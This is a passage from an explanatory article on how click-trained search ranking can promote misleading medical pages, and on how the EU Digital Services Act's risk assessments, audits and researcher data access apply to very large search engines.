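Outcomes other than return visits would be more informative for search. With patients' consent, a health service that ran its own search engine might learn whether people with sinus infections later obtained antibiotics they didn't need. A general search engine would have to combine its logs with medical records to do this, and many people would reasonably refuse to allow that.

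### Duties under the Digital Services Act

All of these methods let the company set its own objective. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, adds some outside supervision. It places special duties on search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing as such engines in April 2023.

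At least once a year, these companies must assess serious risks from the design and use of their services. The Act lists risks to public health, elections, fundamental rights and the protection of children, among others, and requires companies to consider how their algorithms contribute. They must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find, which may include testing and changing those algorithms. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

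The Act doesn't ban training on clicks or prescribe a better signal. If a search engine repeatedly promoted misleading medical pages, its operator might have to treat this as a public health risk, but it would first have to look for the problem. A company that measures only clicks and satisfaction could miss the pharmacy's page in its risk assessment for the same reason that its ranking promoted it, and so could an auditor who relied on the company's metrics.

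In March 2024 the Commission asked several companies, including the operators of Google Search and Bing, how they were handling the risks of generative AI, such as false answers. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover risks from the platform's recommendation algorithms.

The Act also allows approved researchers to request data from very large search engines to study these risks. With suitable records, they could check whether pages that rise in the rankings because of clicks are less accurate than the pages they displace.
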